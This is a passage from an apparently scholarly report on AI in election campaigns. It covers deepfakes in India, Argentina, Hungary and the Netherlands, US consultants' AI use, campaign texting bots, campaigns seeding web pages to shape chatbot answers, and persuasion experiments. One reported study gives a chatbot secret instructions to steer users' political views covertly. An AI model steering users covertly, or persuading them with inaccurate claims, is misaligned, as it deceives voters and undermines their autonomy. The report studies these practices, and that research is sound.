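Pettit's test for a norm depends on the approval that people expect from others, and by that test neither country had a norm against parties cloning their own leaders. Indian parties avoided cloning between 2020 and 2024 mainly because the technology was still crude and expensive. When it improved, they adopted it together, and the country's most powerful politician praised it. Indonesian scholars describe a similar lack of norms. Bukhori, Shabrina and Irwansyah, in *Framing Pemberitaan Etika dan Regulasi Penggunaan Foto Artificial Intelligence (AI) pada Kampanye*, write that the ethical and regulatory problems emerged along with the court's ruling. An article in the Indonesian election commission's own journal, *Transformation of Electoral Campaigns*, lists thin regulation and the public's low familiarity with technology among the obstacles to using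 AI well.

Faking an opponent is a harder case, and researchers who know India disagree about what limited it in 2024. Daepp and colleagues concluded that legal fears and concern for reputation restrained creators. Waghre argues that parties lacked the tools and capacity, and that their later conduct shows what they had wanted to do all along. In 2025 the tools improved and official accounts posted more attacks even as the law became stricter, which supports Waghre's view of parties. But Daepp's team drew its evidence mostly from consultants, influencers and start-up founders, who can lose clients or go to jail and so have more reason for restraint than a ruling party that expects no penalty.

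In India, adoption took four years for clones of a party's own leaders, but only about ten months separated the Maharashtra clips from the hostile videos that both main parties posted in September 2025. It is harder to establish whether parties copied each other. The Congress and BJP videos came out within days of each other, too close for one to have prompted the other, and no party has admitted copying. In Indonesia, use of synthetic media was widespread in the first national campaign with the new tools, and there is no second campaign for comparison.

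Parties now face weaker consequences when they are caught. In 2020, three days of criticism led the BJP to disown a video that insulted only Kejriwal. The Maharashtra clips, which accused people in what seem to be forged voices, stayed online for more than a year. There is almost no evidence on whether voters have become more accepting, because no pollster seems to have asked Indian or Indonesian voters the same question about campaign AI over several years.

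The parties' own quarrels are a rough substitute. In September 2026 Congress and the BJP mocked each other with AI pictures in the style of 1980s snapshots, according to the newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). One showed a van in Gujarat, Modi's home state, and the other a bar dancer in Italy, the birthplace of the former Congress president Sonia Gandhi. *BJP slams Congress over 'AI image' of INDIA bloc's Ramlila Maidan rally* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that two months later the BJP attacked Congress over an allegedly AI-made picture of an opposition rally in Delhi. Both parties evidently think open jokes are fair but still expect voters to be angry about a fake passed off as real. That expectation is all that remains of a norm against such fakes, and each party seems to enforce it only against the other.

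The 2026 state elections gave parties no clear lesson about whether AI helps them win. The BJP won West Bengal and kept Assam, the two states where its official accounts had used AI most aggressively. But two of the three governments that fell, in Kerala and Tamil Nadu, belonged to parties that had also used AI (election results from Rizwan, 2026, *Assembly Polls 2026*). Seven more states vote in 2027, and intelligence agencies have warned of deepfakes of leading politicians there. *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026) reports that the agencies expect the danger to come from "anti-national elements", but much of the unlabelled material in 2026 came from the parties themselves.

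## Argentina and Hungary: from campaign novelty to official attack tool

In Argentina's 2023 presidential race, both campaigns cloned their own leaders and faked their opponents at the same time, whereas Indian parties had spent years cloning their own leaders before they regularly faked opponents. Most of the Argentine material was either labelled or too silly to believe. Eighteen months later, accounts close to the new government spread an unlabelled fake of a former president the night before a vote. In Hungary, the ruling party, Fidesz, filled the 2026 election campaign with AI videos attacking its opponent, and lost by almost twenty points.

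### Argentina's 2023 presidential race

In Argentina's presidential run-off on 19 November 2023, economy minister Sergio Massa faced Javier Milei, a libertarian economist known for his outbursts on television. Massa's staff trained a free image generator on photographs of more than a dozen politicians so they could put any of them in any scene. Deccan Herald's *Is Argentina the first AI election?*, which reprints a New York Times report, describes images of Massa as Indiana Jones and as the hero of a Soviet-style poster, and of Milei as a zombie and a villain in a straitjacket. Milei shared what appeared to be AI images of Massa as a Chinese communist leader and of himself as a cuddly lion. Those images drew more than 30 million views.

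One of the Massa campaign's videos came closer to forgery. Milei had said that a market in human organs fitted his philosophy, and in the video a fake Milei advised parents to consider "the economic potential" of their children's organs. The campaign posted it on an Instagram account called "A.I. for the Homeland", with a caption about asking an AI to help Milei explain the business. When reporters showed Massa the video, he said, "I don't agree with that use." His spokesperson later said it was a clearly labelled joke, and the campaign said it used AI to entertain and make political points, not to deceive. The article quotes no defence from Milei's side.

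Other people were less open. Context's *How AI shaped Milei's path to Argentina presidency* describes a doctored video that added Massa's image and voice to existing footage to make him appear to be using drugs. Critics also used a real video of an exhausted Massa to accuse him of taking drugs. His supporters called it a deepfake, and his own campaign had to confirm that it was real. Patricia Bullrich, who had failed to reach the run-off, suggested that embarrassing recordings of her economic adviser were fabricated, and it is still unclear whether they were.

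Milei won, but since both camps had used AI heavily, his victory told other parties little about whether it worked.

### The fake Macri video

Mauricio Macri, president from 2015 to 2019, leads PRO, a right-wing party that competed with Milei's party, La Libertad Avanza, in the Buenos Aires city election of 18 May 2025. The night before, a fake video on X showed Macri withdrawing PRO's leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and asking people to vote for Manuel Adorni, Milei's spokesman. A second fake showed Lospennato standing down. Argentina bans campaigning just before a vote, so PRO had little time and limited means to reply.

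According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Mauricio Macri denounces deepfake AI videos spread by pro-Milei trolls*, the accounts that spread the videos included one that many people attribute to Santiago Caputo, an influential Milei adviser, and "Gordo Dan", run by Daniel Parisini, a streamer on the government's communications team. Euronews (2025) reported the day after the vote that the origin of the Macri video was still unclear.

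PRO's lawyers complained to the city's electoral tribunal at 22:57, and the judges signed their order before three in the morning. The order, Tribunal Electoral de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires' *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (2025), identifies nine accounts and gives X two hours from receipt to delete the posts. But PRO had to draft and deliver the notice before the two hours could begin. PRO had also asked the judges to tell Milei's party not to endorse the video or benefit from it. The judges did not do so, and sent the case to prosecutors.

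The governing side responded to the fake Macri video in different ways. The party denied involvement, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* (2025). Milei said, "Macri has become a whiner", and later defended the posts as free speech, according to Ground News' *Milei Defends the Broadcast of a Fake Video that Harms Macri*. Adorni said it would be better if such things didn't happen, but that there had been fakes of him too. Only the cabinet chief, Guillermo Francos, called the use of AI wrong and wanted those responsible found, according to La Voz de San Justo's *Francos, sobre el video falso de Macri*.

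Bullrich, by then Milei's security minister, said that what mattered was that the video was "not official", not who was spreading it, according to La Nación's *Patricia Bullrich respaldó a LLA tras el video falso*. Under her test, a party breaks no norm if a supporter posts the video, even a supporter who works with the government. Francos stopped short of the harsher responses, such as calling for expulsion, that hurt candidates most in Hobolt and Osnabrügge's experiment.

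Adorni came first and Lospennato came third with 15.9%. The video may have changed some votes, but it appeared too late for any poll to measure its effect.

Argentine law allows between two months and two years in prison for deceiving someone into voting a certain way. In July 2025, four years after a publicist posted two fake videos of Senate candidate Mario Negri, the National Electoral Chamber upheld the publicist's prosecution. The ruling also set a demanding test, requiring that the deception be strong enough to keep its target from working out the truth (Cámara Nacional Electoral, 2025). This could help whoever made the Macri fake, because a source close to Macri had told reporters that its poor production quality alone should give it away.

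In August, Adorni and Milei themselves shared a manipulated video of Axel Kicillof, the Peronist governor of Buenos Aires province. La Nación's *Kicillof le contestó a Milei por difundir una fake news sobre él* (2025) reports that Adorni posted it with the word "Fin" ("The end"). An editor could have made the clip without AI. But within three months of the Macri affair, the president and his spokesman were willing to do under their own names what Bullrich had excused because it was unofficial.

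Before the province voted in September, deepfakes showed both Milei and Kicillof criticising their own governments, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Spread Political Disinformation in Argentina* (2025). Fakes appeared again on the eve of the October national election. One showed Macri telling people to vote for Provincias Unidas, a rival alliance, because of his differences with Milei. Todo Jujuy, a news site, found that this video and the May fake were altered versions of the same 2015 campaign advertisement. In another, the Peronist candidate Jorge Taiana appeared to withdraw in favour of the far left. Particle News' *Argentina opens two probes into AI deepfakes targeting Taiana and Macri*, a summary of press coverage, lists opposition-aligned accounts among those that spread the fakes. Fact-checkers at Chequeado (2025) wrote that AI had become a frequent tool for disinformation,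 mainly through videos of invented statements about proposals and candidacies.

These cases do not show that labelled play turned into deception within two years, because different people made the two kinds of video. A presidential campaign published the organ video on an account it openly ran, while accounts with no official status spread the fake Macri. Deception was also there from the start, in the Negri videos of 2021 and the doctored footage of Massa. The larger change was in how leading politicians reacted. Massa disowned a labelled joke by his own staff, whereas Milei mocked the victim of an unlabelled fake that told people to vote for his candidate. Some of that difference surely comes from the two men themselves, and would have appeared in 2023 if a fake like the Macri one had helped Milei then.

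### Fidesz's AI campaign in Hungary

Fidesz had governed Hungary under Viktor Orbán since 2010. Its challenger in the election of 12 April 2026 was Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party had become a serious force only two years earlier. Krekó, Demény and colleagues at Political Capital, a Budapest think tank, wrote the fullest account of the campaign. They published a short version, *Hungary's 2026 Election*, with the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-backed network that studies disinformation. They conclude that Fidesz used AI disinformation more than any party in another EU country had.

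*Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record, and the table lists some of the videos it describes. The National Resistance Movement is a campaign group that backs Fidesz.

| Date | Published by | What the video shows | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | National Resistance Movement | A cartoon about Tisza's alleged plans for the country | 28 million |
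| 13 October 2025 | Fidesz's parliamentary group | Magyar smashing a cardboard figure of Orbán | 239,000 |
| 17 October 2025 | National Resistance Movement | Magyar muttering in a straitjacket | 7.4 million |
| 28 October 2025 | Balázs Orbán, Fidesz's campaign chief | Magyar speaking about pension cuts in other people's words | 500,000 |
| 31 October 2025 | National Resistance Movement | Magyar dragging a young man from his home into the army | 10 million |
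| December 2025 | National Resistance Movement | A Tisza Santa Claus bringing harmful gifts | 17 million |
| 4 February 2026 | Viktor Orbán | Ursula von der Leyen, head of the European Commission, phoning Magyar with orders | 1.8 million |
| 18–19 February 2026 | Fidesz and its Budapest branch | A girl waiting for her father, whom soldiers execute | 1.5 million |

These figures are for plays, not individual viewers. Hungary has 8.1 million registered voters, so 28 million plays must include many repeats. Meta's advertising records show that the Santa Claus video reached at least 1.9 million different users, about one for every nine times it was played.

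Fidesz had campaigned on the war in Ukraine in 2022 and against the "Brussels elite" in 2024, according to EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026). It then used AI to illustrate the next version of this message, that a Tisza government would send Hungarians' money and sons to Ukraine. Most of the videos showed plainly invented scenes, and Orbán told his followers that AI had made the phone call.

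The pension video was a more serious breach, because it showed Magyar saying things that other people connected with his party had said. The US Senate Republicans could at least argue that Schumer's words were his own. Magyar announced he would file a criminal complaint.

Fidesz also removed a disclosure that one of its own politicians had given. According to Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025), Balázs Németh, the spokesman for the party's parliamentary group, said on a programme that a clip was not a real recording. The group then posted an excerpt with the warning edited out, so that the clip seemed real, and commented that Magyar's nerves were wearing thin. Németh had earlier said he feared this sort of fake.

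The execution video caused the greatest outrage, although it impersonated no one. Magyar called it "soulless manipulation". According to RBC-Ukraine, Gergely Gulyás, Orbán's chief of staff, did not deny that it was AI-generated and defended it as reflecting the reality of war. These accounts report no apology from the government.

### A campaign without paid political advertising

Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU after September 2025, just before new EU rules on it took effect. This hurt Fidesz most. In the first nine months of the year, the party and its allies spent €9.2 million on the two companies' platforms, 87% of all political ad spending on those platforms in Hungary, according to Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026).

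AI videos helped Fidesz's allies get round the ban because the companies' filters were slow to recognise cartoons and invented scenes as political. Meta classified the Santa Claus advertisements as political only after they had finished running. When Meta removed an advertisement, some sponsors immediately reposted it. Paid promotion explains much of the gap in the table between the millions of views for the National Resistance Movement and the few hundred thousand for the post by Fidesz's parliamentary group.

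Two anonymous Facebook pages ran 473 advertisements with AI-generated war scenes, all aimed at the constituency of the justice minister, Bence Tuzson. Four of the videos got 182,000 to 210,000 plays each in a district with about 76,000 voters.

The ban may have pushed Fidesz towards AI, as Political Capital suggests. But the wave of videos began in October, when the ban coincided with the approach of the election and the release of cheap, realistic video software. Fidesz's allies would probably have used the software even without the ban.

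### How the opposition responded

Tisza did not copy the technique on any scale. Magyar used leaks and inside information to warn voters about smears before they appeared, a tactic psychologists call prebunking. His supporters had learned to look for fakes. In a survey of 1,000 adults in late March, 88% of Tisza supporters but only 53% of Fidesz supporters said they had seen political videos they believed to be AI-made. Fidesz supporters may have seen fewer such videos, or recognised fewer of them.

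The small Democratic Coalition, which wanted to end voting rights for Hungarians living abroad, was the one opposition party that took up AI. In early February, about four months after Fidesz's October wave, a news outlet linked to the party posted six realistic videos in which Hungarians abroad say they will vote for Orbán and then laugh mockingly. EDMO also reported AI advertisements on a suspicious page that attacked a Tisza candidate on behalf of one from the Democratic Coalition. Those advertisements are poor evidence that the party was imitating Fidesz, because Political Capital found pages posing as opposition parties to take votes from Tisza.

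### The result and the limits of the tactic

Tisza won 55.8% of the domestic party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats. Fidesz won 36.3% and 52 seats, and the Democratic Coalition won no seats.

Krekó and colleagues argue that the tactic is limited because a party can show AI content to most of the public without making it acceptable or winning over enough voters. In the March survey, 90% of Hungarians called the use of AI-made or manipulated videos in politics entirely unacceptable. Of the 73% who said they had come across such videos, more than a third had at some point believed one and later learned that it was fake. But the message about war lost ground, and Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* cites polls in which the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026.

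Public disapproval of AI can explain only part of the defeat, because many people who disapproved still backed Fidesz. If 30% of adults supported the party, and they included all of the 10% who did not call such videos entirely unacceptable, two-thirds of its supporters would still have condemned a practice their party used constantly. The Americans whom Jungherr and colleagues surveyed also objected to the method without abandoning their party.

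Fidesz was also in trouble before the AI videos multiplied. By June 2025, 53% of Hungarians thought Magyar would be a competent prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán. Krekó and colleagues themselves point to a trusted challenger, voters' concern with healthcare and corruption, tiredness with government propaganda, and investigative journalism. Since trailing candidates tend to attack more, Fidesz's weakness may have led to the AI campaign more than the campaign weakened Fidesz.

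### The Dutch apology

In the Netherlands a party leader did apologise. On 24 July 2025 a Facebook page posted an AI-made photograph of two policemen leading away Frans Timmermans, leader of the GroenLinks-PvdA alliance, in handcuffs. At least ten people replied with death threats. In late October the newspaper De Volkskrant revealed that Maikel Boon and Patrick Crijns, two MPs from Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom (PVV), secretly ran the page, according to DutchNews' *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats* (2025). The page disappeared soon after the paper contacted them, and Timmermans's party went to the police.

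Two days before the general election, Wilders, who had earlier reposted material from the page, called the men's actions "inappropriate and scandalous" and apologised to Timmermans. DutchReview's *Two right-wing PVV MPs caught creating fake AI images of opposition leader* reports that he refused to take either man off the party's list of candidates. The PVV fell from 37 seats to 26, but it was already polling at about 27 in August, before the scandal, according to DutchNews (2025).

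The apology did little to restore restraint. In March 2026, researchers monitored social media in 30 municipalities before local elections and flagged 192 posts with AI-generated visuals in ten days. About 90% carried no label, and the PVV was again the largest producer, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026).

Boon kept his seat but was soon in trouble again for using AI to make two Syrian defendants look more menacing in a court artist's drawing, which he put in a party video. The Guardian's *Dutch far-right party pays damages to court artist* (2026) reports that he apologised and paid after the artist's union demanded damages for breach of copyright. The fake arrest of a party leader had apparently not cost him any money.

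### Who moved first, who copied and who paid

| | First to move | Copying by rivals | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Both presidential campaigns in 2023; accounts close to Milei's government in May 2025 | Fakes of withdrawals and endorsements hit both sides by October 2025 | An order to X to delete posts, and criminal inquiries |
| Hungary | Fidesz and its allies | One small opposition party, after about four months | Condemnation and a heavy defeat with many other causes |
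| Netherlands | Two PVV members of parliament | No clear case among the larger parties | An apology, a police report and damages in a separate dispute |

The leading victims did not respond with fakes of their own. Macri and Timmermans complained to the authorities, and Magyar filed a criminal complaint and warned voters. All three could present themselves as the decent side, as American Democrats did in 2026. The clearest signs of copying are in Argentina, where similar fakes targeted both sides within about five months. Spreading them through unofficial accounts there let a party avoid responsibility.

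Even there, the order of events can't prove copying. The October fake of Macri used the same old advertisement as the May one, so its maker probably knew of the earlier fake or had made both. But in the same week as the October fake, Irish voters saw a deepfake of the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. A false withdrawal is an obvious trick that people in two countries could have thought of separately.

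Claims about votes are even harder to support. In one paper, Political Capital interprets Fidesz's 36% result in Hungary as a sign that the campaign had a significant effect. In another, it argues that the AI content mainly reinforced the views of existing supporters. Both interpretations are plausible, because nobody knows how Fidesz would have done without the videos.

The anonymous pages concentrated their war advertisements in one constituency. Comparing the change in Fidesz's vote there with the change in similar constituencies nearby would partly test whether the advertisements affected the result. But the pages chose that constituency because a minister was defending it, and his allies used other deceptive tactics there too, so even a clear difference would not isolate the effect of AI.

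## AI persuasion that voters do not see: message writing, chatbots and targeting

Hungarians could see Fidesz's AI videos and object to them, but voters usually can't tell when campaigns use AI to draft emails, test slogans on simulated voters, answer text messages or influence what public chatbots such as ChatGPT say about candidates. Consultants in both American parties have adopted these uses with little public dispute.

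### How many consultants use AI

The American Association of Political Consultants asked its members in spring 2025, and again about ten months later, how often they personally used AI for work.

| | April to May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants interviewed | 200 | 213 |
| Margin of error | ±6.8 points | ±6.7 points |
| Use AI every day | 34% | 57% |
| Use AI at least a few times a week | 59% | 83% |
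| Republicans who use it every day | 44% | 64% |
| Democrats who use it every day | 28% | 49% |
| Find AI very effective in their work | 24% | 35% |

The margins of error assume a random sample, but these consultants chose to answer an emailed invitation, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, a 23-point rise in daily use is too big to be chance. The rise came after a survey in which 54% of consultants did not expect AI to change their business fundamentally, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Most Political Consultants Are Using AI, Study Finds*.

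The share of Republican consultants who used AI daily was 16 points higher than the Democratic share in spring 2025 and 15 points higher in March 2026. Each survey included fewer than 100 consultants from each party, so either gap alone could almost be chance, but it appeared both times. The Democratic share in March 2026 was higher than the Republican share had been in spring 2025. If Republican use rose steadily between the surveys, Democrats were about eight months behind. The parties differed more in advertising, where Republican sponsors had made nearly seven times as many ads with AI as Democratic sponsors. Some Democrats remain cautious about AI, and the Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allows Gemini, Axios reported.

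Much of consultants' work with AI is internal. When the AAPC asked consultants in 2026 for the most valuable uses of AI, 38% named drafting proposals and other internal documents, and 37% named summarising research, up from 24% a year earlier. Only 20% named writing emails, texts and fundraising appeals, down from 26% in 2025, though that drop could be due to chance. But a consultant may use AI for a task every day without ranking it among the most valuable.

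*A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, published by Campaigns & Elections, describes a smaller survey that asked more directly about work that reaches voters. It covered 68 campaign professionals, about equally divided between the parties. Of these, 59% used AI to draft copy, 53% to make advertising images or video and 23% to target voters. The same share, 59%, were at least somewhat concerned that voters would react badly to AI in campaigns. Only 12%, about eight people, said they always disclosed AI in material for voters, while 31% never did or had not decided. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by about ten points. Katie Harbath, one of the four newsletter writers and consultants who ran the survey, suspects that campaigns don't disclose partly because they fear a backlash. The experiments on labels also suggested that campaigns have an incentive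 to hide their use of AI.

### Drafted emails and simulated voters

AI has quickly changed how campaigns write fundraising emails. Jonathan Barnes, who runs the Democratic fundraising firm Authentic, told Shuham that AI can now have a draft appeal ready as soon as news breaks. The National Democratic Training Committee advised campaigns in 2025 to think of AI as a capable intern. A year later, the committee's founder compared AI to "a really good deputy".

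Republican strategists also use AI to replace some polling. The company Aaru builds AI agents meant to match the voters of a particular area. A campaign can ask the agents what they think of a candidate, or show them an advertisement and record their reactions. Operatives load polls and news stories into another tool, MiroFish, and ask how an event, such as the end of the Iran war, might change what voters do. Republicans who had used Aaru told Axios that it was much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling and represented an area's voters well.

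Those are customers' impressions, and they don't show whether simulated voters react to a new message as real ones would. Authentic sent fundraising emails to a group of simulated small donors to find out which appeals worked best, but gave up on the tool when the donors fell back on stereotypes about "coastal folks and people of color". A campaign that trusted such a tool could end up writing for a stereotyped version of its own supporters, and nobody outside the campaign would know why its messages had changed.

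### Chatbots that text voters

In the American texting systems, a person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One vendor, Convos, trains each chatbot only on material such as a candidate's website and past remarks, Deseret News (2026) reported. The chatbots also record what voters care about, and campaigns can use that information in later messages.

A group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text more than 1.1 million people in support of Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate in Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election. The messages introduced the sender as "a virtual assistant". Just over 10,000 people replied, fewer than one in a hundred, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Another firm, Vector Political, sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 up to July and held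 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a similar rate per message.

NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* reports that Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and about fifty in the first half of 2026. Some customers have misgivings. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI". He had drafted a proposal to restrict data centres, but his campaign still used chatbots to text voters, which he called probably its most complicated decision. Parsi was far behind in a safe Republican seat, so he fits the competition model's description of a trailing candidate with little to lose.

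Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told NPR that clients don't want to go public about using AI, partly to protect a competitive advantage and partly because they don't know how voters will react. Josh Justice, who runs a texting company that relies on human senders, said he did not think it was ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. He has a business reason to think so, but he is one of the few insiders to have said it on the record.

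AI phone calls have spread less in the United States than in India. In early 2024, The Nation (2024) warned that a rich candidate with no real base "could buy an army of these things". Within days, the Federal Communications Commission ruled against AI voices in automated calls, which probably helps explain why vendors turned to text. In April 2026, a Republican operative still described persuasive AI phone agents as a future prospect.

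### Influencing what public chatbots say

Campaigns also try to shape the answers voters get from chatbots that the campaigns don't control. Chatbots now search the web for current information, so a candidate can change an answer by changing the pages a chatbot is likely to find. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature, added questions and answers about himself to his website. A chatbot that had recommended his primary opponent then favoured him, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). The research company Caucus AI found that text added to Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer about twelve minutes later.

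Lloyd was following advice from CampSight, a tool that a progressive group launched in June 2026. By late October about 200 campaigns were using it, for offices from Congress to school boards, Shuham reported. Jordan Haines, the group's chief technology officer, compared this work to the way candidates have always tried to shape press coverage. He also said the answers were influencing what some candidates thought about a policy, as well as how they described it.

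Publishing a clear statement of one's policies probably helps voters. The firm Visigent proposed going further for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, with hundreds of pages designed for chatbots, Reddit posts, and paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*. A voter who asked a chatbot about housing might then get an answer that drew on material the campaign had paid for, without any sign of that. The proposal is evidence of what consultants offer, but it does not show whether Minogue's campaign, which did not comment, followed the advice.

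The technique doesn't require a campaign. Ben Torres Ezrick used AI to build an election site called the Ballot Brief on his own. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports that in tests by *The Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. A citation doesn't prove that the site changed the substance of an answer, but these rates suggest that few sites compete to be cited by chatbots on local races.

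Candidates' websites probably influence chatbots' answers less in prominent contests. A chatbot can check claims about a famous senator against thousands of news stories, but in a state legislative primary, the candidate's own website may be its main source. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that chatbots tested by researchers for a Democratic-aligned firm would not endorse a candidate, though they often drew on the detailed policy pages of Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia. AI companies told NOTUS that they train their models to resist manipulation by political actors.

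### Why campaigns expect chatbots to work

The best evidence for the vendors' case is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about a non-political topic.

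| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions and had been paid to research the issues. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

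The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it wrote more in less time. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

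Campaign texting vendors don't send 294-word replies like those in the experiments. Tom Carroll, the head of Convos, told NPR that the era of the long political text is over, and his company's bots open with a sentence and a question. Bots that write so little probably lose the advantage that the AI in the experiments gained by writing more. They would still match a well-prepared debater, and they can talk to thousands of people at once.

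The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on how participants responded to a new request.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had practically disappeared. A campaign could avoid much of this loss by starting its conversations in the final week, when opponents would also have the least time to answer false claims.

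Changing a vote is harder than changing an opinion about a policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The number of votes won also depends on how many people reply. Of the 1.1 million people texted in Wisconsin, 10,000 answered. If all of them had had conversations as persuasive as Hackenburg's, and a 13-point shift meant 13 more votes per hundred people, the bot would have won Taylor about 1,300 votes. At 3.9 points it would have won about 390. Both assumptions are generous, and Taylor won easily anyway.

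### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot covertly tries to persuade people who are using it for their own purposes. The 3,160 participants, registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the team had built. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of the ordinary group also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them about basic income.

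On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the eight weeks of covert argument moved support by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A broader three-question measure did show a covert effect, about a tenth the size of the open one.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When the argument did appear, the median was 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. People also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

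Timing explains part of the gap between 1 and 21 points. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while many people in the covert group had last seen the argument days or weeks before they were surveyed. If the 21-point effect faded as fast as the opinion changes in Hackenburg's follow-up, about 3 points would remain after several months. This comparison is rough because the studies asked different questions in different countries, but it suggests that the lasting difference is much smaller than twentyfold.

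This experiment imitates an AI company that secretly steers its users, which no campaign has the power to do. For campaigns, it shows only that a message inserted into a conversation about something else has little effect. It is less informative about efforts to shape chatbots' answers, because a voter who asks about a candidate has already raised the subject. Few voters ask, though. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote.

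Texting bots fall somewhere between the two studies. They argue openly, as in Hackenburg's experiments, but campaigns have to find people willing to talk to them, which Velez's team found difficult. No published experiment has randomly assigned real voters to a campaign's texting bot and then checked how they voted.

### Efficiency or erosion

Most of these uses of AI arguably break no norm. Politicians have used speechwriters for generations, and consultants tested slogans on focus groups long before they could simulate those groups with AI. In the 2026 AAPC survey, 80% of consultants thought it ethical to test and refine advertisements with machine learning, about the same as the year before. The public objections that Jungherr and colleagues recorded may reflect little more than dislike of AI.

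The best argument that a norm still exists is that consultants keep quiet about using AI. Most of those in the small survey feared a backlash, so they seem to expect disapproval, which is part of what makes a norm. But voters can't penalise a practice they don't know about, and by the time they find out, almost every campaign may depend on it. They could not then punish one party by voting for the other. With 83% of consultants using AI every week, a campaign already runs little risk of being singled out.

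Secrecy has a more innocent explanation, though. A firm may hide a tool that its customers dislike without believing that it is wrong to use it. Consultants do still draw ethical lines. Only 14% thought it ethical to make, without disclosure, a realistic recording of a candidate reading out a quotation that had appeared only in print. With disclosure the figure was 48%. The Senate Republicans' video of Schumer used much the same technique, so opinion in the trade was divided on it even with a label. (The question did not say whether the candidate was a client or an opponent.)

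The argument that AI erodes campaign norms is weak for drafting and testing messages but stronger for chatbots that let voters think they are talking to a person. Older expectations of honesty apply to these chatbots, and some vendors still respect them. The Wisconsin bot identified itself as AI, and Convos says that some people talk for longer when they know they are dealing with AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. If this is true, vendors have a commercial reason to be honest, but the evidence is a seller's anecdote. Nobody has counted how many campaigns use bots that do not disclose that they are AI.

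The dispute over data-driven targeting suggests what could happen with AI persuasion. In 2012 journalists admired Barack Obama's re-election campaign for its use of voter data and a Facebook app that reached supporters' friends. That year Joseph Turow and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania found that 86% of Americans did not want political advertising tailored to their interests, but campaigns continued to tailor it. In 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Cambridge Analytica closed, and Facebook later paid a $5 billion penalty. Google restricted targeting for election advertisements in 2019, but targeting remained an ordinary campaign practice.

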